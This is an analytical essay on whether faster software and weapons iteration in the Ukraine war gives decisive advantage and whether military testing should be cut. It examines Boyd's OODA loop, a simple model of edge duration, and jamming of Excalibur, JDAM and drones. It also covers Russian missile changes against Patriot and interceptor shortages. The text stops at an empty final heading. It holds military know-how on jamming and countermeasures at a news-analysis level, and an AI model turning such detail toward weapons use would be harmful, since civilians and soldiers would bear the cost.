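# Rapid iteration of military AI: whether it gives decisive advantage, and what it means for testing

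## The claim that the faster side wins

Rapid iteration means releasing a working version of software early, fixing the faults that appear in use, and releasing it again. Commercial firms may do this many times a year. Armed forces have traditionally worked more slowly. Officials wrote down what a weapon had to do, a contractor built it, testers tried it, and units kept it for years with few changes. But since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, engineers on both sides have reworked drones, radios and jammers in months, weeks and sometimes days. Some of the software they change contains artificial intelligence, such as programs that steer a drone over the last part of its flight.

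The update cycle is the time between seeing a problem in use and having a changed system back in use. If jamming, the disruption of radio links or satellite navigation, starts to throw drones off course on 1 March, and drones with corrected software are flying over the same ground on 29 March, the update cycle is four weeks. A countermeasure is anything an opponent does to make a weapon or sensor work less well. The countermeasure lag is the time between a new system's first use and the opponent's effective countermeasure.

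Many officials and analysts think that the side that iterates faster wins. *Too Critical to Fail* (Patt, 2024), a written statement to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, argues that the nation able to quickly assemble, deploy and keep updating its forces "will hold a decisive advantage". Patt is a fellow of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, and used to work at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former defence minister of Ukraine, makes the same case in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, arguing that the decisive advantage belongs to those who can "shorten the loop between combat experience, technical adaptation, and redeployment".

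Two claims tend to run together in this debate, and it helps to pull them apart:

- (A) A shorter update cycle gives an advantage that decides conflicts.
- (B) Testing before deployment should therefore be cut.

Neither man asserts B in those words. Patt's main target is the "authority to operate", a security approval that software must have before it can run on military networks. Zagorodnyuk lists testing as one stage of the classical sequence (requirements, tender, development, test, production, fielding) and calls the whole sequence too slow to remain relevant in a war like Ukraine's. That argument could easily lead to B, and the US government has moved partway towards it. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), records that the defence secretary ordered his department in November 2025 to reduce test oversight and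 streamline test requirements. The Pentagon's "speed wins" memorandum followed in January 2026.

Much in A depends on what "decisive" means, because an army can gain temporary advantages for years without ever gaining a decisive one. A temporary advantage brings better results until the opponent adapts, while a decisive advantage is large and lasting enough to settle a campaign or a war.

### What testing is, and what B needs besides A

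American practice separates developmental testing from operational testing. In developmental testing, the builder or the programme finds and fixes faults. Engineers compare the system with its written requirements, starting with components and software and working up to the whole system, as the National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) describes. In operational testing, ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works in its mission. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), written by outside advisers to the Pentagon, quotes the statutory purpose of an operational test, which is to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users".

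In a developmental test of a drone's new anti-jamming software, engineers on a range switch on a jammer of known strength and measure how far the drone drifts. In an operational test, a crew who have never met the engineers fly the drone at night and in the rain, against a mock enemy who keeps moving the jammer. The drone might hold its course perfectly in the first test and still fail in the second because the crew can't tell when the software has taken over the steering.

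Now suppose that A is true, and that the shorter cycle really does decide wars. B still does not follow. Somebody who wants to get from one to the other has to add something like these five premises:

1. (Bottleneck) Testing takes up enough of the update cycle that cutting it makes the cycle noticeably shorter.
2. (Net saving) The time saved before release does not go straight back into finding and repairing, in the field, the faults that tests would have caught.
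3. (Working changes) Changes that skip tests still work often enough to give the edge that A promises.
4. (Tolerable harm) The faults that get through cost less, in soldiers' and civilians' lives and in crews' trust in their equipment, than the delay would have cost.
5. (No better way) Doing less testing is the best way to save the time, as against doing the same testing faster, or alongside development, or partly after release.

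Each of these could be true for one system and false for another. (Tolerable harm) is fairly easy to accept for a small drone that misses its target, since the loss may be one cheap drone, but very hard to accept for an air-defence battery that might mistake a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile.

The evidence for (Bottleneck) is weaker than people's confidence in it. Patt himself blames the paperwork for the authority to operate, which he says can take months or even years, and which programmes often have to repeat because one service does not accept another's approval. This paperwork is part of security review, so shortening operational tests would not reduce it. GAO does report that weapons programmes often cite problems discovered in testing as a reason for being late, but it sees testing as frequently just the "canary in the coal mine", which exposes unrealistic promises about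 cost and performance and does not cause the problems it finds.

In an earlier review, covering fiscal years 2010 to 2014, GAO counted 454 programmes under the Pentagon's operational test director. Officials of the military services believed that 42 of these, about 9%, had had significant disputes with the director over operational testing, which may have affected cost and schedule. This figure is only suggestive, because it leaves out the time that undisputed testing took and predates the current push for speed. Still, the officials named few programmes even though they had every reason to complain.

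(No better way) looks even weaker. The Defense Science Board considered the problem that worries Patt, rapidly improving adversaries and slow American programmes, and recommended continuous testing integrated with development, training and operations, partly because much of what people learn about a system comes after the formal tests. GAO has found that leading companies get their speed from repeated short rounds of design, testing and user feedback, and it faults the Pentagon's policies for mostly omitting this approach for the programmes that receive most of the money. Neither body defends the present system, and GAO thinks that traditional testing does little to speed up development because it reacts to a design instead of helping to shape it. But both recommend earlier and more frequent testing as the remedy, so a reader who fully accepts A could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon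 should hire more testers.

### Boyd's loop and the radar war

The claim that the faster side wins is much older than modern software. It is usually traced to Colonel John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot and instructor who spent his retirement giving briefings on how people win and lose fights. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a posthumous edition of his slides, Boyd (2018) starts from air combat and calls for a fighter that can both lose and gain energy more quickly than its adversary while out-turning it. *Fast transients?* (2010), on the website Slightly East of New, which is devoted to his work, explains that this was new because designers had concentrated until about the late 1960s on gaining energy to fly higher and faster, while Boyd cared about how quickly a fighter could switch between gaining and losing energy.

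On the next slide he generalises that to win at anything, one should operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop). The idea grew from a 1976 briefing that contains the slogan "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives", reproduced in *The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017).

In Boyd's account, speed throws opponents into confusion and disorder because they cannot form a picture that matches what is happening. Drone engineers rely on a somewhat different mechanism. A jamming crew facing a reprogrammed radio may understand what has changed but still need five weeks to build a countermeasure. So Boyd's historical cases, even if one accepts his reading of them, support A less than people who cite him suppose.

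Boyd also meant something subtler than raw speed. Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, says Boyd's "rapidity" includes knowing when to slow down. INFORMS (2010), the American society for operations research, complains that people often reduce his work to the claim that the shorter loop always wins, and adds that he abhorred over-simplification. The Strategy Bridge's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* makes the most important point for software, which is that speed only hastens "an inappropriate decision or action" when someone misunderstands the situation. For an engineer, that action is an update that solves the wrong problem.

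The step from winning fights to winning wars has its own critics. Cavanaugh (2021), in *The Weakness of OODA*, argues that tactics do not add up to strategy. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition outpaced the Iraqi army and finished the ground campaign in a hundred hours, and yet few would call the following three decades of Western policy in Iraq a success. He is setting the bar rather high. The ground campaign did drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and so on the definition used here it was decisive for that campaign. (It is poor evidence for A all the same, since the coalition was also much stronger in the air, and since the speed in question was that of tanks, not of engineers.)

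Boyd's own slides, reproduced by Richards, contain a better illustration. One chart sorts Blitzkrieg operations, the fast armoured offensives Boyd admired, into successes and failures. Poland in 1939 and France in 1940 are among the successes. The German war in Russia appears three times in each column, as a success in 1941, in the summer of 1942 and in early 1943, and as a failure in the winter of 1941–42, in the autumn and winter of 1942–43, and in the summer of 1943. Using the same method, the German army defeated France before it could adjust, but alternately won and lost against the Soviet Union, which had the space and reserves to survive the first blow.

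The closer parallel to today's contest is the radar and jamming war of 1939–45, in which scientists on each side worked to blind the other's instruments. In July 1943 British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped clouds of foil strips, code-named Window, that filled German radar screens with false echoes, and British losses fell sharply. German fighter pilots changed their tactics within weeks. Over the following winter their night fighters received a new radar on a wavelength the foil did not affect, and in March 1944 the British lost more than ninety bombers in a single raid on Nuremberg. The foil gave a real but temporary advantage. The British had understood the trick by 1942 but held it back for fear that the Germans would copy it against British radar. Using a new technique early also lets the opponent start copying or countering it sooner.

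### An illustrative model

Simple arithmetic makes the race easier to think about. The numbers below are illustrative and not fitted to any war.

Let *a* be a side's update cycle in weeks and *b* the opponent's countermeasure lag. The side fields a change that works. For *b* weeks it has a working edge, until the countermeasure arrives. It then needs *a* weeks to field the next change, and during those weeks it has no edge. The pattern repeats every *a* + *b* weeks, so the side holds an edge for a share of the time equal to

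*b* / (*a* + *b*).

If the opponent needs eight weeks to counter each change, a four-week update cycle gives an edge 67% of the time, an eight-week cycle 50%, and a twelve-week cycle 40%. Shortening the cycle helps more when it is already short. Going from twelve weeks to eight adds 10 percentage points, while going from eight to four adds 17. However, the share of time with an edge depends only on the ratio of the update cycle to the countermeasure lag, so fielding changes that take the opponent twice as long to counter increases it as much as halving the update cycle.

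The trouble begins when one looks for real values to put in. Patt's written statement says that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before Russian jamming catches up with it and someone has to reprogram or replace it. According to Defense One's *Today’s battles happen at the pace of software*, a news report of the same hearing, he told the subcommittee that Ukrainian radios last about three weeks. Here is what that discrepancy does to the result, with the eight-week case in between:

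| Update cycle | Countermeasure after 3 weeks | after 8 weeks | after 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 43% | 67% | 76% |
| 8 weeks | 27% | 50% | 62% |
| 12 weeks | 20% | 40% | 52% |

An army that updates every twelve weeks does better against a slow opponent than an army that updates every four weeks does against a fast one. Perhaps both of Patt's figures are right, for different radios or different months. But anyone estimating how much a given cut in the update cycle helps needs to know which figure applies.

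The formula leaves out several things. The most important for B is that some changes do not work. Suppose that only half of a side's updates work, and that each failed attempt takes another full cycle. A four-week update cycle then takes eight weeks on average to produce a working change, and the 67% drops to 50%, the same as for a side that takes eight weeks and gets it right every time. The formula also leaves out scale of production, so it treats an edge on fifty drones the same as an edge on fifty thousand. It omits manpower, though an army short of infantry may be unable to use the weeks in which its drones get through, and tactics, which can blunt a new weapon before any engineer has looked at it. The model also assumes that work on the next change starts only once the last one has failed. A side that keeps a finished change in reserve could close the gap almost entirely, and its measured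 update cycle would then be a poor guide to how long the engineering took.

Even if the percentage were correct, it would measure only how much of the time a side had an edge, not how large the edge was. A side could hold a small edge for two-thirds of a war and still lose the war.

### What would count as evidence for A

If the claim that the faster side wins is meaningful, some observations should make a fair-minded person more confident in it, and others less confident.

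The most basic evidence is measured performance over time: hit rates or interception rates for the same system, recorded before and after each side's changes. A high rate in a weapon's first month shows only that it worked while it was new. A later fall doesn't prove that the enemy adapted, because rates also fall when good crews die, the weather turns or the easy targets run out. Patt says that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones reach about 50% "efficiency", while units that depend on companies and longer supply chains struggle to reach 20%. He credits his Ukrainian examples to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. The gap is wide enough to take seriously, but it would be stronger evidence with a definition of efficiency and some assurance that the units with programmers did not also have the best pilots and the most money. Because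 the comparison is between units in the same army, it also doesn't show what happens when the enemy speeds up too.

A predicts that the side with the shorter cycle will usually come out ahead. Testing this requires a record of when each side adapted, including cases where the faster side gained nothing. It also requires checking whether success or wealth explains the speed, since an army that is already winning, or is richer, can afford more engineers and will iterate faster for that reason.

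The hardest test of the claim is whether the gain from faster iteration showed in campaign results, such as ground taken or held, losses that one side could not sustain, or an enemy forced to stop. On this test, Zagorodnyuk's own essay weakens his case. He describes a phase of the war marked more by intense technical competition than by territorial gains. Ukraine is ahead in some areas and Russia in others, and cheap precision weapons and constant surveillance seem, for the present, to favour the defender. When both armies adapt quickly, their gains may largely cancel out. The claim might then hold for a war between a fast army and a slow one, but not for this war.

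## Guided shells in 2023 and Patriot interceptions in 2025

People who argue that fast adaptation wins wars often cite two declines in Ukraine. The hit rate of the American Excalibur shell fell from 70% to 6%, and Ukraine's interception rate for Russian ballistic missiles fell from 37% to 6%. Both declines happened in some form, but sources disagree about how fast the shell's hit rate fell, and analysts still do not know why more missiles started getting through.

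### Excalibur: six weeks or several months

Excalibur is a 155 mm artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a set of coordinates. Ukrainian gunners fired it from American M777 howitzers at guns and armoured vehicles about 15 to 24 miles away.

Most people quote the figures Patt gave Congress in March 2024. He said the shell's "efficiency" was 70% when Ukraine first used it and 6% six weeks later, once the Russians had adapted their electronic warfare. He credited this to Watling but named no document and gave no dates. Alongside his three-month estimate for radios, he also said that a new weapon stays at its peak for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge.

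The Ukrainian military's figures show a slower fall. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported on confidential assessments in which the share of Excalibur shells that hit their targets fell from more than 50% early in 2023 to below 10% over the next several months. The New York Times, whose reporter saw one of the reports, gave a high of 55%, then 7% in July and 6% in August 2023. Both newspapers described the same Ukrainian research, so they do not confirm each other. Patt's series ends at the same 6% and may come from that research too, although he does not say so.

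Whether the countermeasure took six weeks or several months matters a good deal for the claim that the faster side wins. Under the formula from the previous section, an army that needs twelve weeks to field a change has an edge 33% of the time if the opponent's countermeasure takes six weeks, and 63% of the time if it takes twenty. Patt counts his six weeks from the shell's first use in Ukraine, but the Ukrainian series starts only in early 2023, so it can't be used to measure the lag from first use. M777 howitzers were in action in Ukraine by November 2022. If gunners were already firing Excalibur from them at about that time, a hit rate still above 50% early in 2023 would mean that the Russians took longer than six weeks to counter it.

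Jamming works on such a shell because GPS signals come from satellites about 20,000 km up and arrive so faint that a transmitter on the ground can drown them out. The Royal United Services Institute article *Jamming JDAM* describes how American designers addressed this in the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. They encrypted the military signal and built receivers that reject anything without the encryption. This protects a weapon against false signals, but a powerful enough jammer can still stop the receiver from picking up the real one. They also added an inertial unit, which tracks the bomb's movement without an outside signal. The bomb should land within about 5 m of its target with GPS, and within about 30 m on the inertial unit alone.

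So the designers assumed that jamming would make the weapon less accurate but still usable. The Ukrainian assessments put some jammed JDAMs about 20 m off target and others more than a kilometre off, far outside the 30 m that the backup was supposed to guarantee. According to the Post, nobody had used these Western arms before against an enemy with Russia's ability to jam GPS. A senior American defence official told the paper that the Pentagon had expected Russian electronic warfare to defeat some guided munitions. If so, Ukrainian gunners found out which ones by using them in combat.

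The Ukrainian series is better evidence than Patt's because it rests on direct observation of where shells landed. According to the assessment, however, gunners fired far fewer shells later in the period and many went unobserved, so the precise success rate was unclear. Suppose, for illustration, that the 6% in August came from one hit in sixteen observed shots. The true rate could then have been anywhere from nearly zero to about 30%. Even 30% would be a steep fall from 55%, so the decline is real, but the data are too thin to distinguish 7% from 6% or to establish 6% as a floor.

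Gunners had largely stopped using Excalibur before the United States stopped sending it, partly because it needs time-consuming calculations and programming that an ordinary shell does not. The crews who kept using it may not have been typical. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that do not rely on GPS, and the Post could not establish why. The assessment attributes Excalibur's decline to GPS jamming, which is very probably the main cause but may not be the only one if shells without GPS were failing too.

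The Excalibur figures also cannot show what a faster update would have achieved, because there was no update. A Ukrainian official said that Kyiv reported the problem and got no response, and that the Americans then stopped deliveries. Patt calls the shell a weapon "handicapped by lack of software adaptability". He may well be right, but testing whether adapting helps requires data from a weapon that was changed.

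### The patched bomb and the discarded one

JDAM comes closer to being that weapon. Ukraine began dropping an extended-range version in February 2023, and it surprised the Russians. In March a Ukrainian air force spokesperson praised its accuracy. In April leaked American documents showed concern that jamming was making some of the bombs miss. The Ukrainian assessments also show success rates falling within weeks. Ukraine sent its data to the Americans, and in May they and the manufacturers delivered guidance systems that resisted jamming better. Over the summer the Russians stepped up their countermeasures, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July.

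That gives an update cycle of perhaps two or three months and a countermeasure lag of about the same or a little less. By the formula, Ukraine would have had an advantage about half the time or less. But the bomb's hit rate was above 60% for much of the year, and Ukraine was still using it in May 2024. Under the formula, a countermeasure makes a weapon stop working entirely, whereas Russian jamming seems to have lowered the bomb's hit rate but left it far above Excalibur's.

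It is tempting to read the two weapons as an experiment, since the same enemy jammed both of them in the same year and only the one that got a patch kept working. I​n favour of that reading, the timing fits. Against it, a 500 lb bomb can miss by more than a shell can and still destroy something, and an aircraft releases it in quite different conditions. The comparison does support a modest version of the claim about speed, that a weapon with updates does better than a weapon without them. It gives no support to cutting tests. The Ukrainian officials who complained about delay blamed an overly bureaucratic process for getting fixes, and said nothing about testing. (The American official rejected the complaint, and said that solutions sometimes came within hours or days, but gave no examples.)

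The Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB) shows what can go wrong when people field an adaptation before it works. American engineers adapted it from the air-dropped GBU-39 for HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, to give the artillery more range. The GBU-39 reached Ukraine in November 2023, and nearly 90% of those dropped hit their targets, partly because the small bomb is hard to detect and intercept. Ukrainian officials found the ground-launched version ineffective by comparison, and in May 2024 the Americans were working on changes before sending it again.

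William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, had said the month before that an adapted weapon, which other experts identified as the GLSDB, failed for several reasons, including jamming, tactical problems and logistical problems. He said of soldiers fighting for their lives that "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside." In the previous section's terms, this bears on (Working changes) and on the part of (Tolerable harm) that concerns crews' trust. A bad release makes users less willing to try the next one, and a later patch cannot easily restore that willingness.

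Some remedies for jamming did not depend on a short software cycle. Jamming can push HIMARS rockets 50 feet or more off target, so Ukrainian forces sometimes sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing. In January 2024 Ukraine's military command asked for older, unguided cluster rockets, which have no satellite link to jam. The Post's sources also said the British Storm Shadow cruise missile resisted jamming better, because it does not depend on GPS alone and can match the ground below against an internal map.

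The GBU-39's record also fits poorly with Patt's figure of two weeks. The Ukrainian military wrote its assessments between autumn 2023 and April 2024, and the bomb's rate of nearly 90% comes from drops made after November. The officials who spoke to the Post expected the weapons that still worked to become much less effective "within a year". Two years later an Estonian officer, Lieutenant Colonel Taavi Liias, said in ERR News' *Officer* that technology radically changes the fighting about once a year. Lags of two weeks, three months and a year are all plausible for different systems. The lag is probably near the short end for jammed radios, including those on small drones, and nearer the long end for a missile defence system, as the Patriot case suggests.

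### From 37% to 6%: the missile figures

Ballistic missiles climb under rocket power, then dive at several times the speed of sound, leaving defenders minutes and sometimes seconds to respond. Russia's main ballistic missile is the ground-launched Iskander-M, which has a range of up to 500 km. Russia also fires the air-launched Kinzhal and the North Korean KN-23. Patriot, an American set of radars, launchers and interceptor missiles, is the only system in Ukraine that can stop them, and in autumn 2025 Ukraine had about six batteries. The most capable Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3, has to hit the incoming warhead directly.

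On 2 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Russia had probably modified its missiles. *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (Balachuk, 2025) gives the fullest summary. Officials told the newspaper that Iskanders and Kinzhals now fly a normal path at first, then dive steeply or manoeuvre in ways that confuse the interceptors. Ukraine's interception rate rose over the summer to 37% in August, then fell to 6% in September, although Russia launched fewer missiles. One former Ukrainian official called the change a "game-changer for Russia". The Centre for Information Resilience, a London research group, compiled the rates from Ukrainian air force data, according to *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses* (The Moscow Times, 2025).

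Russia had changed its missiles by the spring of 2025, which does not fit a sudden software breakthrough in September. Balachuk also quotes a US inspector general's report covering April to June 2025, which already attributed Ukraine's difficulties to "recent Russian tactical improvements", including missiles that change course in flight. Wilk and Żochowski (2025), in *Mutual attacks on border energy infrastructure*, an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, add that the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, Yuriy Ihnat, confirmed the decline on 5 October but said that the problem was not new and that countermeasures had been in development for six months. Yet after the spring changes, Ukraine had its best months of the year against the changed missiles. Perhaps Ukraine adapted and Russia changed the missiles again in September, or perhaps something other than the missiles changed.

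### Why the counts disagree

RUSI's *Iskander*, published later that autumn, uses a dataset compiled by the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk. The dataset records Russia firing 179 Iskander-Ms and KN-23s from June to the end of September, of which Ukraine intercepted 67, or 37.4%. From 1 to 24 October, it records 78 launches and 14 interceptions, or 18%.

RUSI's 37.4% for four months is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's 37% for August, because RUSI's period includes September, when the rate was only 6%. The size of the gap depends on how many ballistic missiles Russia launched in September. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol IX*, a monthly count published with Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, reports 188 cruise and ballistic missiles that month, about a fifth of them ballistic, or roughly 38. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol X* counts 108 ballistic missiles in October,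 a rise of 240%, which implies about 32 in September. On either count, a 6% rate means about two ballistic missiles were intercepted that month.

Subtracting September from RUSI's totals leaves about 65 of some 145 missiles shot down in June, July and August, or 45%. The Financial Times, however, described a rate that rose to 37% in August. If neither June nor July was better than August, Ukraine would have shot down at most about 55 missiles from June through September, but RUSI counts 67. So either Ukraine did much better in June or July than in August, which would mean the decline started before September, or the two counts measure different things.

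Both may be true. Welsch puts the summer interception rate at 40 to 50%, which agrees with the 45%. But RUSI's summer total leaves out the Kinzhal, which the newspaper's account includes, and such choices can change the rate considerably. In October the air force claimed to have shot down 17 Iskanders and KN-23s and 6 Kinzhals, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian air defense forces destroy over 11,000 Russian drones, missiles in October*. Dividing all 23 by Welsch's 108 launches gives 21%, while counting only the 17 gives roughly the 15% he reports. For November the Konrad Adenauer Foundation reports 106 launches and a rate of about 30%. The air force claimed 26 interceptions that month, according to Ukrainian News' *In November, air defense destroyed over 9,700 russian drones and missiles*, which makes 25%. So between October and November the rate either doubled, from about 15% to about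 30%, or rose four points, from 21% to 25%, if calculated from the air force's totals.

Welsch's account of September also changed. At the time he reported that missile interception rates had changed little, with a tendency towards fewer ballistic interceptions. A month later he wrote that the rate had fallen since September to below 20%. He says his monthly counts are approximate.

RUSI's most useful finding is that the results were uneven. Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of the summer's 50 attacks. Six engagements account for 52 of the 67 interceptions, including one in which Ukraine shot down all eight missiles and another in which it shot down 17 of 27. Results tend to be all or nothing, so almost no night had an interception rate close to the average. A single month's rate also depends heavily on luck. If September had included one more attack in which Ukraine shot down all eight missiles,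 the month's rate would have been between 22% and 25% instead of 6%.

The newspaper's rates also depend on where Russia aims. Wilk and Żochowski point out that they cover every ballistic missile Russia fired, including many aimed at places with no Patriot battery, where the chance of an interception is close to zero. Suppose a Patriot battery stops half of the missiles that come its way. If 74% of launches are aimed at defended places, the national rate is 37%. If Russia switches targets so that only 12% are, the national rate falls to 6%, although neither the missile nor the Patriot has changed. These proportions are invented, but RUSI notes that Russia did make a shift of this kind, turning over several months to training sites around places such as Sumy and Poltava.

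The switch of targets cannot explain the whole decline. RUSI finds that even in places where a Patriot was known to be present, such as Kyiv and Odesa, the interception rate fell considerably, to 15% over 2024, and was not very high in any month of 2025. It gives a maximum of 30%, around Odesa. Unless that figure applies to Odesa alone, it is hard to reconcile with the rate of 37.4% nationwide over four months, because defended sites should have a higher rate than the country as a whole.

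### What changed in the missile

RUSI's authors, Sam Cranny-Evans and Sidharth Kaushal, weigh up three explanations for the latest decline.

- **A steeper path.** Russia may be firing the Iskander higher, so that it comes down faster. Defenders then have less time, and a faster missile can turn harder near its target. The price is range, which fits the shift towards targets within 150 to 200 km of Russian-held territory. Against this, the PAC-3 has hit faster test targets than the Iskander could ever be, so sharp turns should not defeat it. Patriot's older PAC-2 interceptor, which Ukraine also uses, may be more vulnerable.
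- **Better decoys.** The Iskander can release decoys as it comes down, and experts told the authors that Russia now uses them more often. Improved decoys would fit the reports of a software upgrade better than a steeper path does. But apart from those reports, there is no concrete evidence for it.
- **Larger, better coordinated salvos.** The authors find this unconvincing. Ukraine has faced salvos since the start of the war, other missiles often did not strike the Iskanders' targets, and on some readings of the data Ukraine does better when more Iskanders come at once.

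They conclude that the cause is still open and that the path and the decoys deserve further study. The answer matters a great deal for the claim that the faster side wins. If the decoys are the cause, Russian programmers may have beaten American ones. If the steeper path is the cause, the authors think the change would need only minor software changes, if any, because crews can already programme most missiles to fly on several paths. In that case, the example people cite for the power of rapid software updates could be mainly a change of tactics.

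American updates to Patriot were slow. Ukraine shares its Patriot data with the Pentagon and the manufacturers, who use it to update the system, but officials told the Financial Times that the updates often lag behind Russian changes. If the countermeasures that Ihnat described began in about April 2025 and were still unfinished in October, the update cycle was more than six months. A bad update can kill friendly aircrew, as Patriot's errors did in 2003, so its engineers probably move more carefully than a drone workshop does.

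### 2026 and the shortage of interceptors

The interception rate later rose above 6%. On 25 November 2025 Ukraine reported an unusually successful night against Iskanders and Kinzhals, which Army Recognition's *Ukraine reports high interception rate against Russian Iskander and Kinzhal missiles* compares with RUSI's long-run average of 24%. Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIII* reports that the rate rose to nearly 40% of about 76 missiles in January 2026, the highest since August. He suggests that a delivery of PAC-3 interceptors that month caused the rise.

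Since then the interception rate has fallen again. In June 2026 the Ukrainian outlet Racurs, citing NATO data, put it at 17% in *Украинская ПВО перехватила 90% дронов, но только 17% баллистических ракет* ("Ukrainian air defence intercepted 90% of drones but only 17% of ballistic missiles"). Axe (2026), in *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?*, gives 7% for October. For September to November, UNIAN's *Українська ППО збила лише 8% російських балістичних ракет за три місяці* ("Ukrainian air defence shot down only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in three months") cites a Kyiv Post count of 26 interceptions out of an estimated 331 launches. The air force no longer publishes total launches, so the 331 comes from an outside research group. It includes 83 hypersonic missiles that some earlier counts may have left out.

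| Period | Launched | Shot down | Rate | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, before the summer | 128 | 20 | 16% | RUSI |
| June–September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% | RUSI |
| August 2025 | | | 37% | Financial Times |
| September 2025 | | | 6% | Financial Times |
| 1–24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% | RUSI |
| October 2025 | 108 | | about 15% | Welsch |
| November 2025 | 106 | | about 30% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
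| January 2026 | about 76 | | nearly 40% | Welsch |
| September–November 2026 | about 331 | 26 | 8% | UNIAN |

The latest figures are about as bad as those of September 2025, and most accounts attribute them to a shortage of interceptors. *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that there are too few batteries and missiles, after the American and Israeli war with Iran used up many of the missiles. It estimates that the American Patriot stock has fallen by at least 65% from its prewar level. Lockheed Martin delivered just over 600 of the newest PAC-3s in 2025 and hopes to reach 2,000 a year by the end of 2030.

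President Volodymyr Zelensky put American deliveries in 2026 at an average of 12 Patriot interceptors a month, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says US delays on Patriot missiles are 'difficult to understand'* (2026). Russia launched 331 missiles over 83 days, or about 120 a month, so those 12 interceptors would stop 10% if each destroyed a missile. Ukraine has other suppliers and some stock, so it could stop more than that, but the figure is close to the 8% it achieved. UNIAN reports that Washington had not approved any of four planned batches, totaling 40 interceptors, due between September and December. When Russia attacked on 1 December with Iskanders among other missiles, the air force's first count had no ballistic interceptions, which Kasapoğlu, in *Russia Intensifies Winter Missile And Drone Barrage To Exhaust Ukraine’s Air Defenses*, also attributes to the shortage.

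An improved Patriot would raise the share of interceptors that hit, which matters more when there are few of them, but it could not have increased the number available to fire. The national interception rate is also a poor measure of whether an update has worked, because with so few interceptors the rate would barely change.

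## Small drones and jamming in Ukraine

Small drones can be changed much faster than Patriot, whose engineers work on a different continent from the batteries and need months to respond to a change in Russian missiles. The people who fly, repair and build small drones talk to each other, losing one drone costs a few hundred dollars, and both armies have changed their drones constantly since 2023. If fast adaptation gives a decisive advantage anywhere, it should do so with small drones.

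A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Most carry explosives and destroy themselves on impact. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) says one able to destroy a tank can cost as little as $400. One radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and another carries video back. If an opponent jams either link, the drone will usually miss.

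### From two radio bands to a cable

The fullest account of the contest is Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 anonymous interviews. In 2023, she writes, FPV drones worked mainly in two radio bands, at 868 and 915 MHz, so a defender with a jamming module for each band could cover most of the threat. Pilots moved to frequencies that the modules did not cover, and by 2024–25 the drones were using a range from about 300 MHz to 1,200 MHz. A jammer that spreads the same power over a wider range is weaker at each frequency, so defenders needed more and stronger jammers. Molloy reports that a 20-watt module could be effective in 2022–23, but by 2026 anything below about 50 watts per channel was often not worth having. Even so, the jammers along the front do not cover the whole range.

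Pilots also changed the video link. Early FPV drones sent analogue video that anyone with a portable receiver on the right frequency could watch, so soldiers could sometimes see on a screen that a drone was coming for them. Digital links that hop between frequencies made the video much harder to intercept.

Molloy dates these changes only by year and does not record which army moved first. One interviewee describes the Russians shutting down a particular Ukrainian frequency within a couple of days. Similar moves probably happened in many places at once, so there may not have been a clear first mover.

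Switching a drone to fibre-optic control leaves no radio link to jam, because the pilot steers through a glass thread that unwinds from a spool on the drone. According to the Kyiv Independent, the devices units use to detect approaching drones by their radio signals are useless against these drones, as are the expensive jammers that both armies bought in 2024.

Molloy dates the first documented case to 7 March 2024, when Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert known as Flash, identified a Russian FPV drone flying on a cable. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024) cites Russian claims of a first combat use on 13 August 2024 in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had just entered. Those claims concern one model, the Prince Vandal of Novgorod, so both dates could be right. According to the Atlantic Council, the drones first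 appeared at scale that same month because the Ukrainians in Kursk depended on a single supply road. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise* says that Ukrainian troops recorded the first cases in the Sumy region in autumn 2024, which is too late unless it means the first cases on that part of the front.

Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones in earnest, but a Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that their company built one in 2022, and UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?* mentions sporadic use that year. The obstacle was the price of the spool, which was $1,000 for 500 metres of cable. At that price, enough cable for a 15 km flight, the low end of the typical range in January 2026, would have cost $30,000.

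### How long Ukraine took to reply

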